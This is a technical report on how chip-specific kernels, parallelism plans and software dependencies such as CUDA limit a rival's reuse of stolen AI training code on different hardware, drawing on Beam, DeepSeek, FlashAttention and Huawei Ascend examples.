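# How far chip-specific code and software dependence limit the reuse of stolen AI training code

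## What training code needs in order to run

Training code is the software with which a laboratory turns a large body of text into an AI model. It is worth stealing because a holder who also has data, chips and competent staff can use it to make new models, whereas a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, provide only one finished model. Engineers at a frontier laboratory write this code for a particular accelerator (a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or a Huawei Ascend NPU), for a particular network joining thousands of those chips, and for storage, schedulers and monitoring tools that exist only inside the company, so it does not run on computers in general. How much of it would work for a rival who holds the stolen code and wants to use it on different hardware?

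Few laboratories publicly describe a whole training system. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives one of the fuller accounts. It covers a 501-billion-parameter model that the company Reflection pretrained on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 GPUs.

### The layers of a training codebase

The model definition and the training recipe sit at the top. The definition sets the number of layers in the network, their width and how they connect, and the recipe sets the learning rate, batch size and data mixture. Beam has 52 layers and is a mixture of experts (MoE). A dense network uses every parameter to process every token (a word or piece of a word), whereas an MoE has a small router that sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. As a result, only 23.4 billion of Beam's parameters are active at a time.

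Hardware affects some choices even in this layer, which is close to pure mathematics. Early versions of Beam used attention heads of dimension 256. While moving to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the GB300, the team found a correctness bug in the public attention kernel at that size. It settled on 128, which more kernels supported and which did not reduce quality in its experiments. Someone with only the code would see 128 and might assume it was chosen because models learn better with it.

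The framework comes next, usually PyTorch or Google's JAX. It supplies arrays, standard operations on them and automatic differentiation, which derives the backward pass of training from the forward pass. Both frameworks run on several kinds of accelerator, so code that uses only their standard operations depends little on any one chip. Large runs need more than a framework provides, so laboratories build or adapt another library for them. Reflection's library, Unicron, began as a copy of Nvidia's open-source Megatron-LM, while DeepSeek wrote its own.

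The parallelism plan divides the model, its data and its computation among the chips. Large models need one because training them takes more memory than a single chip has. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) puts the memory needed to train Llama-405B, a dense model, at about 12,865 gigabytes, or about 160 times the capacity of an 80-gigabyte GPU. Engineers can split single matrices across chips (tensor parallelism), give successive layers to different chips (pipeline parallelism), copy the model and feed each copy different text (data parallelism), or place different experts on different chips (expert parallelism). Tensor and expert parallelism generate the most traffic between chips, so engineers try to keep them among chips that share the fastest links. Reflection kept both within single racks, using 64 of the 72 GPUs in each.

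A plan for dividing training across chips depends on each chip's memory, how many chips the fast links connect, and the speed of the connections beyond them. Nvidia's engineers tuned DeepSeek-V3 for two generations of the company's chips and chose a different plan for each. They used four pipeline stages on 256 GB200s and did not split individual matrices. On 1,024 older H100s, they used eight stages, split the attention matrices in two, recomputed more intermediate results to save memory, and used a different library to move data to and from the model's experts.

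That traffic passes through a communication library, usually NCCL on Nvidia hardware. The library carries out collective operations, such as adding up numbers held on every chip and returning the total to all of them, or sending different data from each chip to every other chip. It has to match the links, the network cards and the cluster's wiring. Faults can be hard to diagnose. With the NCCL version that Reflection first used, a broken network card made the job hang silently instead of stopping with an error.

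Kernels are small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an accelerator. *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026), a survey, points out that programmers who write kernels need to know the chip's special instructions, how its many threads run in parallel and the sizes and speeds of its memories. They also need to know what else is running. One of Beam's normalisation kernels occupied so many of the GPU's processing units that too few remained for communication, and replacing it shortened each training step by 10 percent. Some kernels are public. The survey lists more than a dozen public kernel libraries, and Reflection took its attention and expert-communication kernels from open sources. A thief gains nothing by stealing public kernels, but would benefit from the ones a laboratory keeps to itself and from knowing which kernels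 to combine.

Beneath the kernels, a compiler translates programs into the chip's machine instructions, and a runtime and a driver load and launch them and manage memory. *EdgeALM* (2026), a paper on designing small inference chips, describes the instruction set as the boundary between software and hardware. The chip's vendor normally supplies the compiler, runtime and driver, so a rival has no need to steal them, but they are built for that vendor's own chips.

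Training code can also depend on internal services outside this stack. Beam's training jobs relied on Reflection's in-house scheduler, its in-house system for collecting measurements, and separate services that wrote checkpoints and removed faulty machines. Code that calls such services fails, even on identical chips, unless those services or substitutes are available.

### One training step

Training repeats a single step many thousands of times, and each step begins with loading data. Reflection's loader read text that earlier programs had converted into token numbers. It fetched this text ahead of time with 16 parallel threads so that the GPUs would not sit idle.

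In the forward pass, the tokens go through the network layer by layer. In an MoE layer, the router picks experts for each token, the communication library sends the token to the chips that hold those experts, the chips process it, and the library returns the results. After the last layer, the model outputs probabilities for the next token at each position, and the code computes the loss, a measure of how far those probabilities were from the actual text.

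The backward pass computes the gradients, which measure how the loss would change with each parameter. It takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because, as DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) shows, each linear layer needs one matrix multiplication going forward and two going back, one for the gradient of the layer's inputs and one for the gradient of its weights.

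Each copy of the model has processed different text and so holds different gradients, which the chips must combine. Only the chips that hold a copy of a given expert combine the gradients for that expert's parameters, so the code has to keep separate communication groups. A good implementation sends the gradients in batches while the backward pass is still running. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, then updates the model. The usual optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages for every parameter, and Reflection also kept a master copy of the parameters in a more precise number format. In Nvidia's calculation for Llama-405B, the optimiser's data take up six times as much memory as the parameters.

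The code periodically saves a checkpoint, a full record from which training can resume. Beam's checkpoints were 7.7 terabytes each, saved every 250 steps. Saving checkpoints is routine, but whether a run finishes depends on it. The Reflection Team counted 103 recoveries in 21.9 days of pretraining.

### Runs, correct, efficient

Ported code, which is code changed to run on different hardware, can "work" in three senses. It runs if it executes without stopping. It is correct if it computes the right values over a whole training run. It is efficient if it is fast enough to compete with the original.

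Engineers notice within minutes when code does not run, but incorrect values are harder to detect, because a slightly wrong gradient does not stop training and the loss may keep falling for a long time. The attention kernel that failed for Reflection on Blackwell produced incorrect results. The team's precautions show how much work it takes to check for such errors. It compared each important kernel with a plain PyTorch version, in both the forward and the backward pass, on inputs that included extreme values. When it changed kernels or clusters, it trained models of increasing size to confirm that the loss was unaffected. After a move between clusters, it also tested statistically whether the step-by-step differences in loss averaged zero. The team could not test for exact equality, since PyTorch can draw different random numbers from the same seed on different hardware generations. It set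 the starting weights on CPUs to remove that source of difference.

A rival who steals only the code lacks the loss curves and logs from the original run, which would supply one side of these comparisons. Those records may be stored on other servers.

### Model FLOPs utilisation

The usual measure of efficiency is model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of a cluster's peak arithmetic speed that goes into useful training computation. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or a multiplication. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) follows the calculation that Google's researchers gave for their model PaLM in 2022:

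MFU = (tokens per second × FLOPs per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOPs per second of one chip)

Training takes about 6N FLOPs per token, where N is the number of active parameters. The forward pass takes 2N, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter, and the backward pass takes 4N. Attention adds a further term that grows with the length of the text. The numerator includes only the operations that the model requires, so it excludes any that the code repeats to save memory.

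Beam, for example, was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. At 6 × 23.4 billion FLOPs per token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Reflection puts the peak speed of one GPU at 2,250 trillion FLOPs per second. Suppose one team trains this model at an MFU of 36 percent and a rival trains it at 12 percent, on the same chips and without interruptions.

| MFU | Chips | Days | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
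| 36% | 6,144 | 7.8 | 1.1 million |
| 12% | 6,144 | 23.3 | 3.4 million |
| 12% | 18,432 | 7.8 | 3.4 million |

The rival needs three times as long or three times as many chips. The last row understates the rival's disadvantage, because MFU tends to fall as a run spreads over more chips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this loss to added communication and to pipeline "bubbles", the idle time while the first and last stages wait for work. It puts the bubbles alone at 15 to 25 percent with four stages.

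*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports a gap of this size. Engineers at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro further on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. The open-source recipe reached 11.67 percent utilization. They raised that to 34.22 percent by changing the parallelism plan, the coordination between accelerators and host processors, and the kernels. The starting code ran, and nothing in the paper suggests that its results were wrong, but it used almost three times as many chip-hours as the tuned code. The extra cost can be modest. DeepSeek reported that the full training of V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or 5.6 million dollars at an assumed rent of 2 dollars an hour, excluding earlier research. Any state and many companies could afford three times that, but they may not be able to get three times the chips.

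Published MFU figures need to be compared with care because they depend on both the model and the method of calculation. Beam's steady MFU in pretraining was 21 percent, far below the 40 percent target that *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends. Reflection had tuned its code closely, but MoE models do little arithmetic relative to the memory and traffic they require. On texts of up to 512,000 tokens, Beam's MFU fell to 7.7 percent, probably in part because Reflection didn't count the core attention arithmetic. MFU also depends on which peak speed is used. Nvidia measured 368 trillion FLOPs per second per H100 on DeepSeek-V3. That is 37 percent of the chip's peak in the 16-bit format BF16, but about 19 percent of its peak in the 8-bit format FP8, which is nominally twice as fast and was used for much of the run. The method can also differ between vendors' chips. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark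 that covers GPUs and TPUs, estimates the arithmetic of a GPU run from the model's design, but for TPUs it uses the compiler's count and divides by active time only.

MFU also leaves out the time a cluster loses to breakdowns. Reflection accounts for this with a separate measure, goodput, which is the share of elapsed time spent on steps that end up in the final model. It reports goodput of 77 percent for Beam's pretraining as a whole and 92.3 percent for the last stretch, after repairs to the infrastructure. A rival with the same kernels but less experienced operators would have lower goodput.

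### The rival's possible situations

What a rival has to replace depends on its hardware. A rival with the same chips and the same kind of network as the original developer can keep every layer from the training recipe down to the driver, and lacks only the developer's internal services and the people who ran them.

If the code runs on a different chip from the same vendor, such as an H100 instead of the GB300 it was written for, the programming language and most libraries still apply, but the kernels and the parallelism plan may not. Nvidia's two plans for DeepSeek-V3 show how much the settings can differ within one product line, and engineers with full knowledge of both chips wrote those plans.

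If the chips come from another vendor, the compiler, the communication library and the kernels all change, and the available number formats may change too. The model definition and much of the framework code stay the same as written, but they may not produce the same model (correctness) or train it at the same speed (MFU).

A rival may also rent matching chips from a cloud provider. That restores the vendor's software layers without porting, but the provider decides how the machines are wired and scheduled, can see who the customer is, and can end the contract. In each of these situations, the rival has to find out which layers still run, which are correct, which are efficient, and how many engineer-months and chip-hours the repairs would take.

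## Why a kernel written for one chip does not run well on another

Kernels depend on the chip more than any other layer of training code. A line of PyTorch that multiplies two matrices specifies only the result, while the kernel that carries it out specifies which part of the chip does each piece of the work, where the data is stored in the meantime, and what has to finish before the next step can start. Engineers choose those details to fit one chip design, and the chips a rival might own differ in all of these respects.

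### How GPUs, TPUs and Ascend chips compute

Nvidia's H100, from the Hopper generation, has 132 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), each of which runs many threads at once. Programmers arrange threads in warps of 32 and combine warps into blocks that each run on a single SM. When one warp waits for data, the SM switches to another. Most of the arithmetic in training happens in tensor cores, units inside each SM that multiply small matrices. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) lists the memories that supply them with data. Main memory holds 80 gigabytes and delivers 3.35 terabytes per second. Shared memory, which the program manages itself, holds only 228 kilobytes per SM but delivers about 31 terabytes per second across the chip. The threads' private registers hold a further 256 kilobytes per SM.

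A Google TPU has a few large cores instead of more than a hundred small ones. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes the cores for dense matrix arithmetic as single-threaded. Google calls these cores TensorCores, but they differ from Nvidia's tensor cores. Their main component is a systolic array, a grid of multipliers in which each cell passes numbers to its neighbours, so the core can use a number many times after reading it once. Because the core has no other threads to switch to, the XLA compiler plans the order of loads and multiplications before the program runs.

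Huawei's Ascend chips divide the work between Cube cores, which multiply matrices, and vector cores, which do nearly everything else. Each core has small buffers, and the program has to move data between them explicitly. A hand-written kernel copies a piece of a matrix from main memory into one buffer, then into the buffers that feed the Cube core, and later copies the result out. The copying engines and the two kinds of core run independently, so the kernel also has to signal when each piece is ready. On the 910B and 910C, results pass from a Cube core to a vector core through memory outside both.

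### One matrix multiplication on three chips

To multiply two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers in BF16, kernels compute the output in tiles. For a tile of 128 by 128, the kernel loads 128 rows of the first matrix and 128 columns of the second, one slice at a time, and uses every loaded number 128 times. This cuts the number of loads by a factor of 128 compared with fetching a full row and column for each output number. A larger tile would cut it further, but it takes up more memory on the chip and leaves fewer tiles to share among the processors.

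On an H100, the 1,024 output tiles are divided among 132 SMs. The partial sums of one tile, at four bytes each, take up 64 kilobytes, a quarter of an SM's register space. If each slice is 64 numbers deep, a pair of input slices takes 32 kilobytes, and shared memory has room for seven pairs. Some warps can therefore load several steps ahead while others run the tensor cores. Barriers stop the computing warps from reading a slice before it arrives and the loading warps from overwriting one still in use.

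| Decision | Nvidia H100 | Google TPU | Huawei Ascend 910B/C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tile size | Multiples of 64 rows, to match the tensor-core instruction, with enough tiles to occupy 132 SMs | Multiples of the array's side; the compiler usually chooses | Small enough for the buffers that feed the Cube and hold its results |
| Memory placement | Inputs in shared memory, partial sums in registers | On-chip memory beside the array; the compiler usually decides | The program copies data through each buffer in turn |
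| Synchronisation | Barriers between loading and computing warps | The compiler mostly fixes the order in advance | Signals between copying engines, Cube cores and vector cores |

The arithmetic is the same on each chip, but a fast H100 kernel consists largely of thread groups, barriers and register allocations, which have no direct equivalent on a TPU or an Ascend chip. An engineer who ports the kernel has to decide again how to organize the work for the new chip.

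### FlashAttention on three generations of Nvidia chips

A kernel can also run well on one generation of Nvidia chips but not on the next. The best-documented case is FlashAttention, a public kernel for the attention operation. Attention multiplies a matrix of queries by a matrix of keys to get a score for each pair of tokens. The softmax step then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of its row. A second multiplication applies the resulting weights to a matrix of values. The score matrix grows with the square of the text's length, and FlashAttention avoids writing it to main memory by computing it tile by tile on the chip, keeping a running maximum and sum for each row.

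| Version | Chip | Share of the chip's peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-2 | A100 (Ampere) | 50–73% |
| FlashAttention-2 | H100 (Hopper) | 35% |
| FlashAttention-3 | H100 (Hopper) | up to 75% |
| FlashAttention-3 | B200 (Blackwell) | does not run |
| FlashAttention-4 | B200 (Blackwell) | up to 71% |

The A100 figure is second-hand, from *FlashAttention 4*, a tutorial by the hosting company centron. The H100 figures are from Shah and colleagues, and the B200 figures are from *FlashAttention-4* by Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026). All are for 16-bit arithmetic.

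FlashAttention-2 reached at best 225 trillion FLOPs per second on the A100 and roughly 350 trillion on the H100, but the H100's peak speed is more than three times the A100's. Shah and colleagues say the kernel used so little of the H100's capacity because it used Ampere's tensor-core instructions instead of Hopper's and ran loading, multiplication and softmax largely in sequence. Hopper has separate hardware that can load data and multiply matrices in the background. Their rewrite assigns some warps only to loading. It also alternates two groups of warps, so that one computes softmax while the other uses the tensor cores for multiplication. In one test, the alternation alone raised speed from 570 to between 620 and 640 trillion FLOPs per second.

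The bottleneck moved on Blackwell because the tensor cores became twice as fast per SM but the unit that computes exponentials did not. Zadouri and colleagues calculate that, for a tile of 128 by 128 with head dimension 128, the two matrix multiplications take 4 × 128³ operations, or 1,024 cycles at 8,192 operations per cycle. The 128² exponentials also take 1,024 cycles, at 16 per cycle. The multiplications would take 2,048 cycles on Hopper, so a kernel could compute the softmax at the same time and finish it early. The two take equally long on a B200, so FlashAttention-4 computes 10 to 25 percent of the exponentials with a polynomial on the SM's ordinary arithmetic units. The backward pass is limited by shared memory, which takes 3,328 cycles per tile, compared with 2,560 for the matrix arithmetic. The kernel reduces the 3,328 cycles to 2,688 by using a Blackwell feature that lets two blocks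 of threads share one multiplication.

Some of this tuning may not carry over even between Blackwell chips. *FLAMIA* (2026), which presents low-precision attention kernels for training, notes that the B300 computes exponentials at twice the B200's rate, so the best mix of hardware and polynomial exponentials probably differs between the two. According to *MpFA* (2026), kernels for Blackwell's consumer cards cannot make full use of its data-centre chips, which supply data to their tensor cores differently. Tuning for the B200 itself also continued to improve. About six months after the FlashAttention-4 paper, *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reported an average speed gain of 7.3 percent over FlashAttention-4 on that chip.

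Engineers can write at a higher level, in a kernel language such as Triton, and let a compiler choose the details. The resulting kernels run slower than hand-written ones, by an amount that varies by chip generation. PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4* reports that on Hopper its Triton attention kernel once reached about 80 percent of the speed of the hand-written FlashAttention-3 and now reaches about 60 percent, because FlashAttention-3 improved faster. On the Blackwell GB200, switching from Triton to FlashAttention-4 made the forward pass 1.6 to 3.2 times as fast.

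### Instructions that exist on only one generation

FlashAttention-3 does not run on a B200 at all. Nvidia designed CUDA to prevent this kind of incompatibility. Its compilers can produce PTX, an instruction language one step above machine code, and the driver translates PTX into the machine code of whichever GPU is present. Nvidia's *Parallel Thread Execution ISA Version 9.0* lists stability across several GPU generations as a goal of the language, and ordinary PTX written for an old chip does run on a new one.

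Since Hopper there have been exceptions. Some features, mostly for programming tensor cores, exist only on a specific architecture, according to an Nvidia guide to CUDA 12.9. Code compiled for them with the suffix "a" runs on only one version of the hardware. With Blackwell, Nvidia added the suffix "f" for features that work across a family of chips, such as the B200 and B300. The exceptions cover only a few instructions, but fast matrix kernels rely on them.

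According to PyTorch, Hopper's matrix instruction, WGMMA, no longer exists on data-centre Blackwell chips. WGMMA needs 128 threads acting together and leaves its result in their registers. On Blackwell, a single thread starts the replacement instruction, and the result goes to tensor memory, a new 256-kilobyte store in each SM. A kernel that arranged its threads and registers around WGMMA therefore needs a new layout for both.

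Nvidia promises only that older code will run on newer chips. A rival is likely to need newer code to run on older chips, because a frontier laboratory writes for the newest chips and a rival with restricted supply may have older ones. With the source code, the rival could recompile ordinary kernels for the older chip. It would have to replace kernels that use Blackwell's tensor-core instructions, or find Hopper versions that the laboratory had kept. Nvidia advises developers to include fallback paths for other chips, but a laboratory that uses only one type of chip has little reason to write them.

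### DeepGEMM and tuning below CUDA

Some engineers tune at a lower level than PTX. DeepSeek released DeepGEMM, its library for multiplying matrices in FP8, in February 2025. The library supported only Hopper's tensor cores, according to its original documentation, and several of its optimisations work only there.

Some kernel code compensates for a weakness in a particular chip. Hopper's tensor cores lose precision when they add up long series of FP8 products, so DeepGEMM regularly moves the partial sums to the chip's ordinary arithmetic units, which add them more precisely. On a chip whose matrix units already add precisely, those extra steps would only slow the kernel down.

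DeepSeek's engineers found that a kernel from Nvidia's own library ran faster when compiled with a newer version of the compiler. Comparing the machine code from the two versions, they saw that one bit had been flipped in a series of addition instructions. They guessed that this let the chip's processing units switch more readily between groups of threads, and wrote a script to flip that bit and a related one in the machine code of their own kernels. Some matrix multiplications ran more than 10 percent faster. The trick depends on the machine code of Nvidia's Hopper chips and on how one compiler generates it.

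The best tile size for a kernel depends partly on how many SMs the chip has. For an output of 256 by 7,168, tiles of 128 by 128 occupy only 112 of Hopper's 132 SMs, so DeepSeek made the tiles 112 wide, which occupies 128 SMs. A B200 has 148 SMs, so the same setting would leave 20 idle. A thief who understands this reasoning can apply it to another chip, but one who copies only the tile width gets a setting chosen for Hopper.

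DeepSeek itself had to restructure *DeepGEMM* in July 2025 to support Blackwell as well. It also dropped the machine-code edit, because Nvidia's compiler had begun to make the same change automatically. The library has since become more important to the company. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using it in place of cuBLAS, Nvidia's standard matrix library, which could not guarantee bit-identical results for a token regardless of its position in a batch. The company also tested, on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, a scheme that overlaps expert computation with communication, but it published only the CUDA implementation.

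### Chip choices in the shape of the model

TPUs can also shape the model definition, as the chip did with Beam's attention heads. Basile and colleagues often see PyTorch models with attention heads fixed at dimension 64, while current TPUs multiply matrices most efficiently at 128 or 256. A dimension of 64 fills at most half of one side of a 128-wide array. Nvidia's newer chips have also moved toward larger dimensions. Hazy Research (2025), a Stanford group, measured the B200's tensor cores and found that they behave like 128-by-128 arrays and reach full speed only when both output dimensions are at least 128.

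A rival that trains a new model can change the shape of the attention heads. For example, it could replace 32 heads of dimension 64 with 16 heads of dimension 128, which keeps the total width and, in standard attention, the sizes of the weight matrices the same. Because this is still a different model, the rival could no longer rely on the laboratory's experiments to judge how well it learns and would have to run some of its own. If the rival also stole weights and wants to continue training them, it has to keep the original shape and accept the lower speed.

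A kernel can also produce wrong results when the model's dimensions differ from those it was written for. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) describes a case in Nvidia's inference software. One kernel was hard-coded for a hidden size of 4,096, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 7,168. A check rejected the larger size, and Nvidia's engineers removed the check instead of extending the kernel. For more than a week, the software ran the model without crashing but generated corrupt text.

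### What dependence on CUDA consists of

The programming language is the smallest part of what a rival to CUDA would have to replace. The platform also includes compilers, drivers, and libraries such as cuBLAS, cuDNN for neural-network operations and CUTLASS for building matrix kernels. Engineers constantly need its profilers, which show where a kernel loses time, and its debuggers, which help them find out why a kernel gives a wrong answer. *AVO* (2026), which uses AI agents to optimise attention kernels, notes that improving on FlashAttention-4 takes deep hardware expertise and repeated debugging and profiling.

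Nvidia's platform depends partly on trained engineers, whose skills nobody can download. Nvidia staff helped to write both FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4. The *FlashAttention-4* project's blog post describes regular work with the company's library teams, who then built many of the techniques into cuDNN until it ran about as fast as FlashAttention-4. CUDA users received that improvement with an update, but users of other chips did not.

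Shan and colleagues measured how large the difference can be when DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out. Two popular open-source inference engines could run it on Nvidia chips immediately. It also ran on AMD's MI355X, but each user got only one or two tokens per second. AMD's engineers raised throughput more than a hundredfold in 26 days, mostly by replacing generic PyTorch operations with kernels written for the chip. Training is harder than generating text because it also needs a backward pass and correct values over months. Still, the case suggests that good engineers can close a very large gap in weeks when they know the chip well and the model's code is public. AMD's team also had the advantage of working for the company that designed the chip.

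A rival with Nvidia chips can install most of this platform from Nvidia, while one with Ascend chips needs Huawei's equivalents. Theft adds only the laboratory's private kernels, with their tuned settings and tests. Even on identical chips, these kernels can improve on public code only so much. FlashAttention-4 reaches 71 percent of a B200's peak speed on its best inputs, so a private kernel doing the same arithmetic in the same number format could be at most about 1.4 times as fast on those inputs. Private kernels would be more useful for operations that public libraries handle badly, such as a laboratory's own variant of attention. On another vendor's chip, the rival could reuse the algorithm and the tests but would have to rewrite the kernel.

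## Ways of porting kernels and how they fail

A rival whose chips differ from the laboratory's has to replace the kernels, but it does not have to write them all by hand. It can translate the stolen CUDA code automatically, recompile kernels that the laboratory wrote in a portable language, link the training code to a library that accepts the same calls on the new chip, or let AI agents write replacements. All four methods can produce code that runs, but they differ in how fast that code is and how easily an engineer can overlook a wrong answer.

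### Translating CUDA code

Three tools convert CUDA programs for AMD's GPUs, which resemble Nvidia's closely enough for much of a program to carry over. AMD's HIPIFY translates CUDA source code into HIP, AMD's counterpart to the CUDA language. Much of this is renaming, because AMD gave HIP nearly the same functions. For example, `cudaMalloc`, which reserves memory on the chip, becomes `hipMalloc`. SCALE, a compiler from the company Spectral Compute, turns CUDA source code directly into machine code for AMD chips. ZLUDA, an open-source project, needs no source code because it replaces Nvidia's driver library and translates the PTX inside a compiled program. Nvidia's CUDA licence forbids users to decompile or disassemble the output of its tools to translate it for other companies' chips, but this would do little to deter a rival holding stolen code.

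These tools fail where the code depends on details of Nvidia's hardware. HIPIFY does not convert PTX embedded in source code, which many of the fastest kernels use to reach the tensor cores. SCALE can read embedded PTX, but AMD's chips have no instruction like Hopper's WGMMA. A translator would have to combine smaller instructions to get the same result, and the kernel's layout of threads and registers would no longer suit those instructions.

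When two chips group threads differently, ported code can give wrong results without stopping or reporting an error. Nvidia's chips run threads in warps of 32, while AMD's MI250, which Huang (2026) describes in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a*, runs them in groups of 64. To add up one number from each thread of a warp, CUDA code typically halves the number of partial sums five times, from 32 to 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. A group of 64 needs six halvings, so translated code that still makes five can return the sum of only half the group.

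An error-free translation still keeps the tile sizes and order of work that engineers chose for the old chip. This problem slowed FlashAttention-2 even when it moved from one generation of Nvidia chips to another. These translation tools target AMD's GPUs, so they help a rival with TPUs or Ascend chips even less.

### Portable kernel languages

OpenAI's Triton lets a programmer describe operations on whole tiles, and the compiler decides how to spread each tile over threads and where to keep the data. The Chinese technology site 雷峰网 reports in *DeepSeek 开源算子工具大礼包，联手华为昇腾，手撕 CUDA 绑定！* that Triton supports AMD and Ascend chips less well than Nvidia's.

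TileLang leaves more of the decisions to the programmer. A team at Peking University built it on Apache TVM, an open-source compiler framework for many kinds of chip, and DeepSeek brought it into production. The programmer uses a syntax close to Python to set the tile sizes, assign each tile to a particular memory and choose how many tiles the chip loads ahead. For example, the line `T.Pipelined(num_stages=3)` sets up a three-stage pipeline, so that the chip fetches one tile while it computes with another. The compiler adds the copying and synchronisation. According to 雷峰网, a matrix multiplication takes a little over 30 lines in TileLang, compared with more than 500 in CUDA.

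The compiler separates its chip-specific parts from the rest. It first maps each operation to the chip's own instructions, such as WGMMA on Hopper or the matrix primitives of Ascend C, Huawei's kernel language. It then collects the chip's specifications in a standard form, applies optimisations for that chip, and generates one program for the host processor and another for the accelerator. To support a new chip, engineers write a new version of these stages and reuse the code that compiles, loads and launches kernels. In September 2026, Nvidia's chips had the most complete support. AMD's and Apple's GPUs and the Ascend 950 had official support, and separate projects covered other Chinese chips.

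The tuned numbers do not carry over so easily. In the H100 example above, a three-stage pipeline with 32-kilobyte pairs of slices takes 96 kilobytes, which fits easily in that chip's shared memory. A chip with smaller buffers needs smaller tiles or fewer stages. In TileLang, this means changing a few lines, but an engineer still has to find values that work well. A kernel written in a portable language can also still be tied to particular chips. TileLang already supported other hardware, but DeepSeek's TileKernels library at first required a Hopper or data-centre Blackwell GPU and did not run even on Nvidia's older A100, according to BestHub's *DeepSeek Quietly Open‑Sources TileKernels to Push GPU Performance to Its Limits*.

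Speed also depends on how much information is available to the compiler in advance. CANN, Huawei's software project, published an example that runs DeepSeek-V4-Flash with TileLang on Huawei's older A3 cards, after converting the weights to BF16. One small operation took 30 microseconds before compilation, 7.5 when compiled for a known input size, and 10 when compiled to handle different sizes. The project's engineers changed the original model as little as possible and warned that their way of dividing it among the cards was not optimal.

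How much this method helps a rival depends on the language the laboratory wrote its kernels in. When DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp in September 2025, it supplied both TileLang and CUDA kernels and recommended TileLang for prototypes, Tom's Hardware reported. A year later, the company said that it had written most of the kernels used to train its V4 models in TileLang. Someone who stole that code would have much less to rewrite than someone who stole a codebase full of CUDA and PTX.

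### DeepSeek's Ascend libraries

Training code calls most kernels through libraries. Engineers can switch to a new library without changing the training code if it offers the same functions with the same inputs and outputs. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released such libraries for Huawei's Ascend chips. Each matches a library DeepSeek had already published for Nvidia chips, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 开源面向华为昇腾算力平台的基础设施组件，与英伟达平台一一对应*. Huawei helped with the engineering, as Reuters reported in Business Standard's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026).

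| Component | Task | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| DeepGEMM-Ascend | Matrix multiplication in BF16, FP8 and FP4 | A new library |
| DeepEP-Ascend | Sending tokens to experts on other chips and combining the results | A new library |
| TileLang | Language and compiler for kernels | Native support for the Ascend 950 |
| TileKernels | Vector arithmetic and memory operations | Ascend support added |
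| FlashMLA | Sparse attention | Ascend support added |
| DeepSelect | Picking the highest-scoring items from a list | Ascend support added |

TechRadar's *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools* reports that programs import DeepGEMM-Ascend under the same Python package name as the Nvidia version and call its functions in the same form, and that they set up and use communication buffers in DeepEP-Ascend as they do in the Nvidia version of DeepEP. Little of the Nvidia code behind these calls could be reused. The Nvidia version of DeepGEMM contains tile widths chosen for 132 SMs and workarounds for Hopper's imprecise FP8 sums, whereas the Ascend version has to handle Huawei's instructions and data layouts.

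TileLang had adapters for older Ascend chips from September 2025, in a separate repository. TechRadar still counts Ascend among the separately maintained targets, but Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools* describes the update as native support for the Ascend 950, in which the compiler generates the code, schedules the work and inserts the synchronisation. DeepSeek says that every TileLang kernel it uses in training now has a fast Ascend implementation, which does not necessarily mean that the same source file runs well on both chips.

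DeepGEMM-Ascend needs an Ascend 950 series chip and CANN 9.20 (the version number is from TechRadar). DeepEP-Ascend also needs UBMEM, a type of connection between chips. A rival with the older 910B or 910C therefore cannot use either library unmodified. Adapting them may take considerable work, because the 950 is the first Ascend generation to combine Huawei's traditional vector processing with GPU-style threads. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* suggests that the software changes this design requires may be one reason for the slow adoption of Huawei's largest 950 systems.

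The best kernel settings may vary even within the 950 series. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) tested a 950PR with 28 Cube cores and 56 vector cores. A small memory test took 182 nanoseconds with 56 blocks of work and 391 with 64, probably because the last eight blocks had to wait for a second round. They also found that the 950 comes in many variants, with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory, because Huawei sorts imperfect chips into several grades. A kernel that fills 56 vector cores will leave some idle on a variant with more cores and need a second round on one with fewer.

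In DeepSeek's headline result, BF16 matrix multiplication on an Ascend 950DT reached 99.8 percent of the chip's theoretical speed under some conditions, Mynavi News reported in *DeepSeek、Huawei Ascend向けAI基盤をオープンソース化。NVIDIA CUDA依存低減へ* (2026). The company ran its published benchmarks on a proof-of-concept kit that it says is not a public release, so outsiders could not easily repeat them. A single matrix multiplication is also the easiest operation to run near peak speed. A training step includes attention, many small operations and traffic between chips, so its MFU can be low even when the matrix kernels run near peak speed.

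Better evidence came two months later, when DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to customers on Ascend 950 chips. Over two hours of real traffic, each stream received about 138 tokens per second, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Work on the kernels and communication, together with spreading the experts over 64 cards instead of 32, raised generation from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens per second per card. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* puts the higher rate at about 30 percent of an Nvidia GB200's throughput at similar responsiveness.

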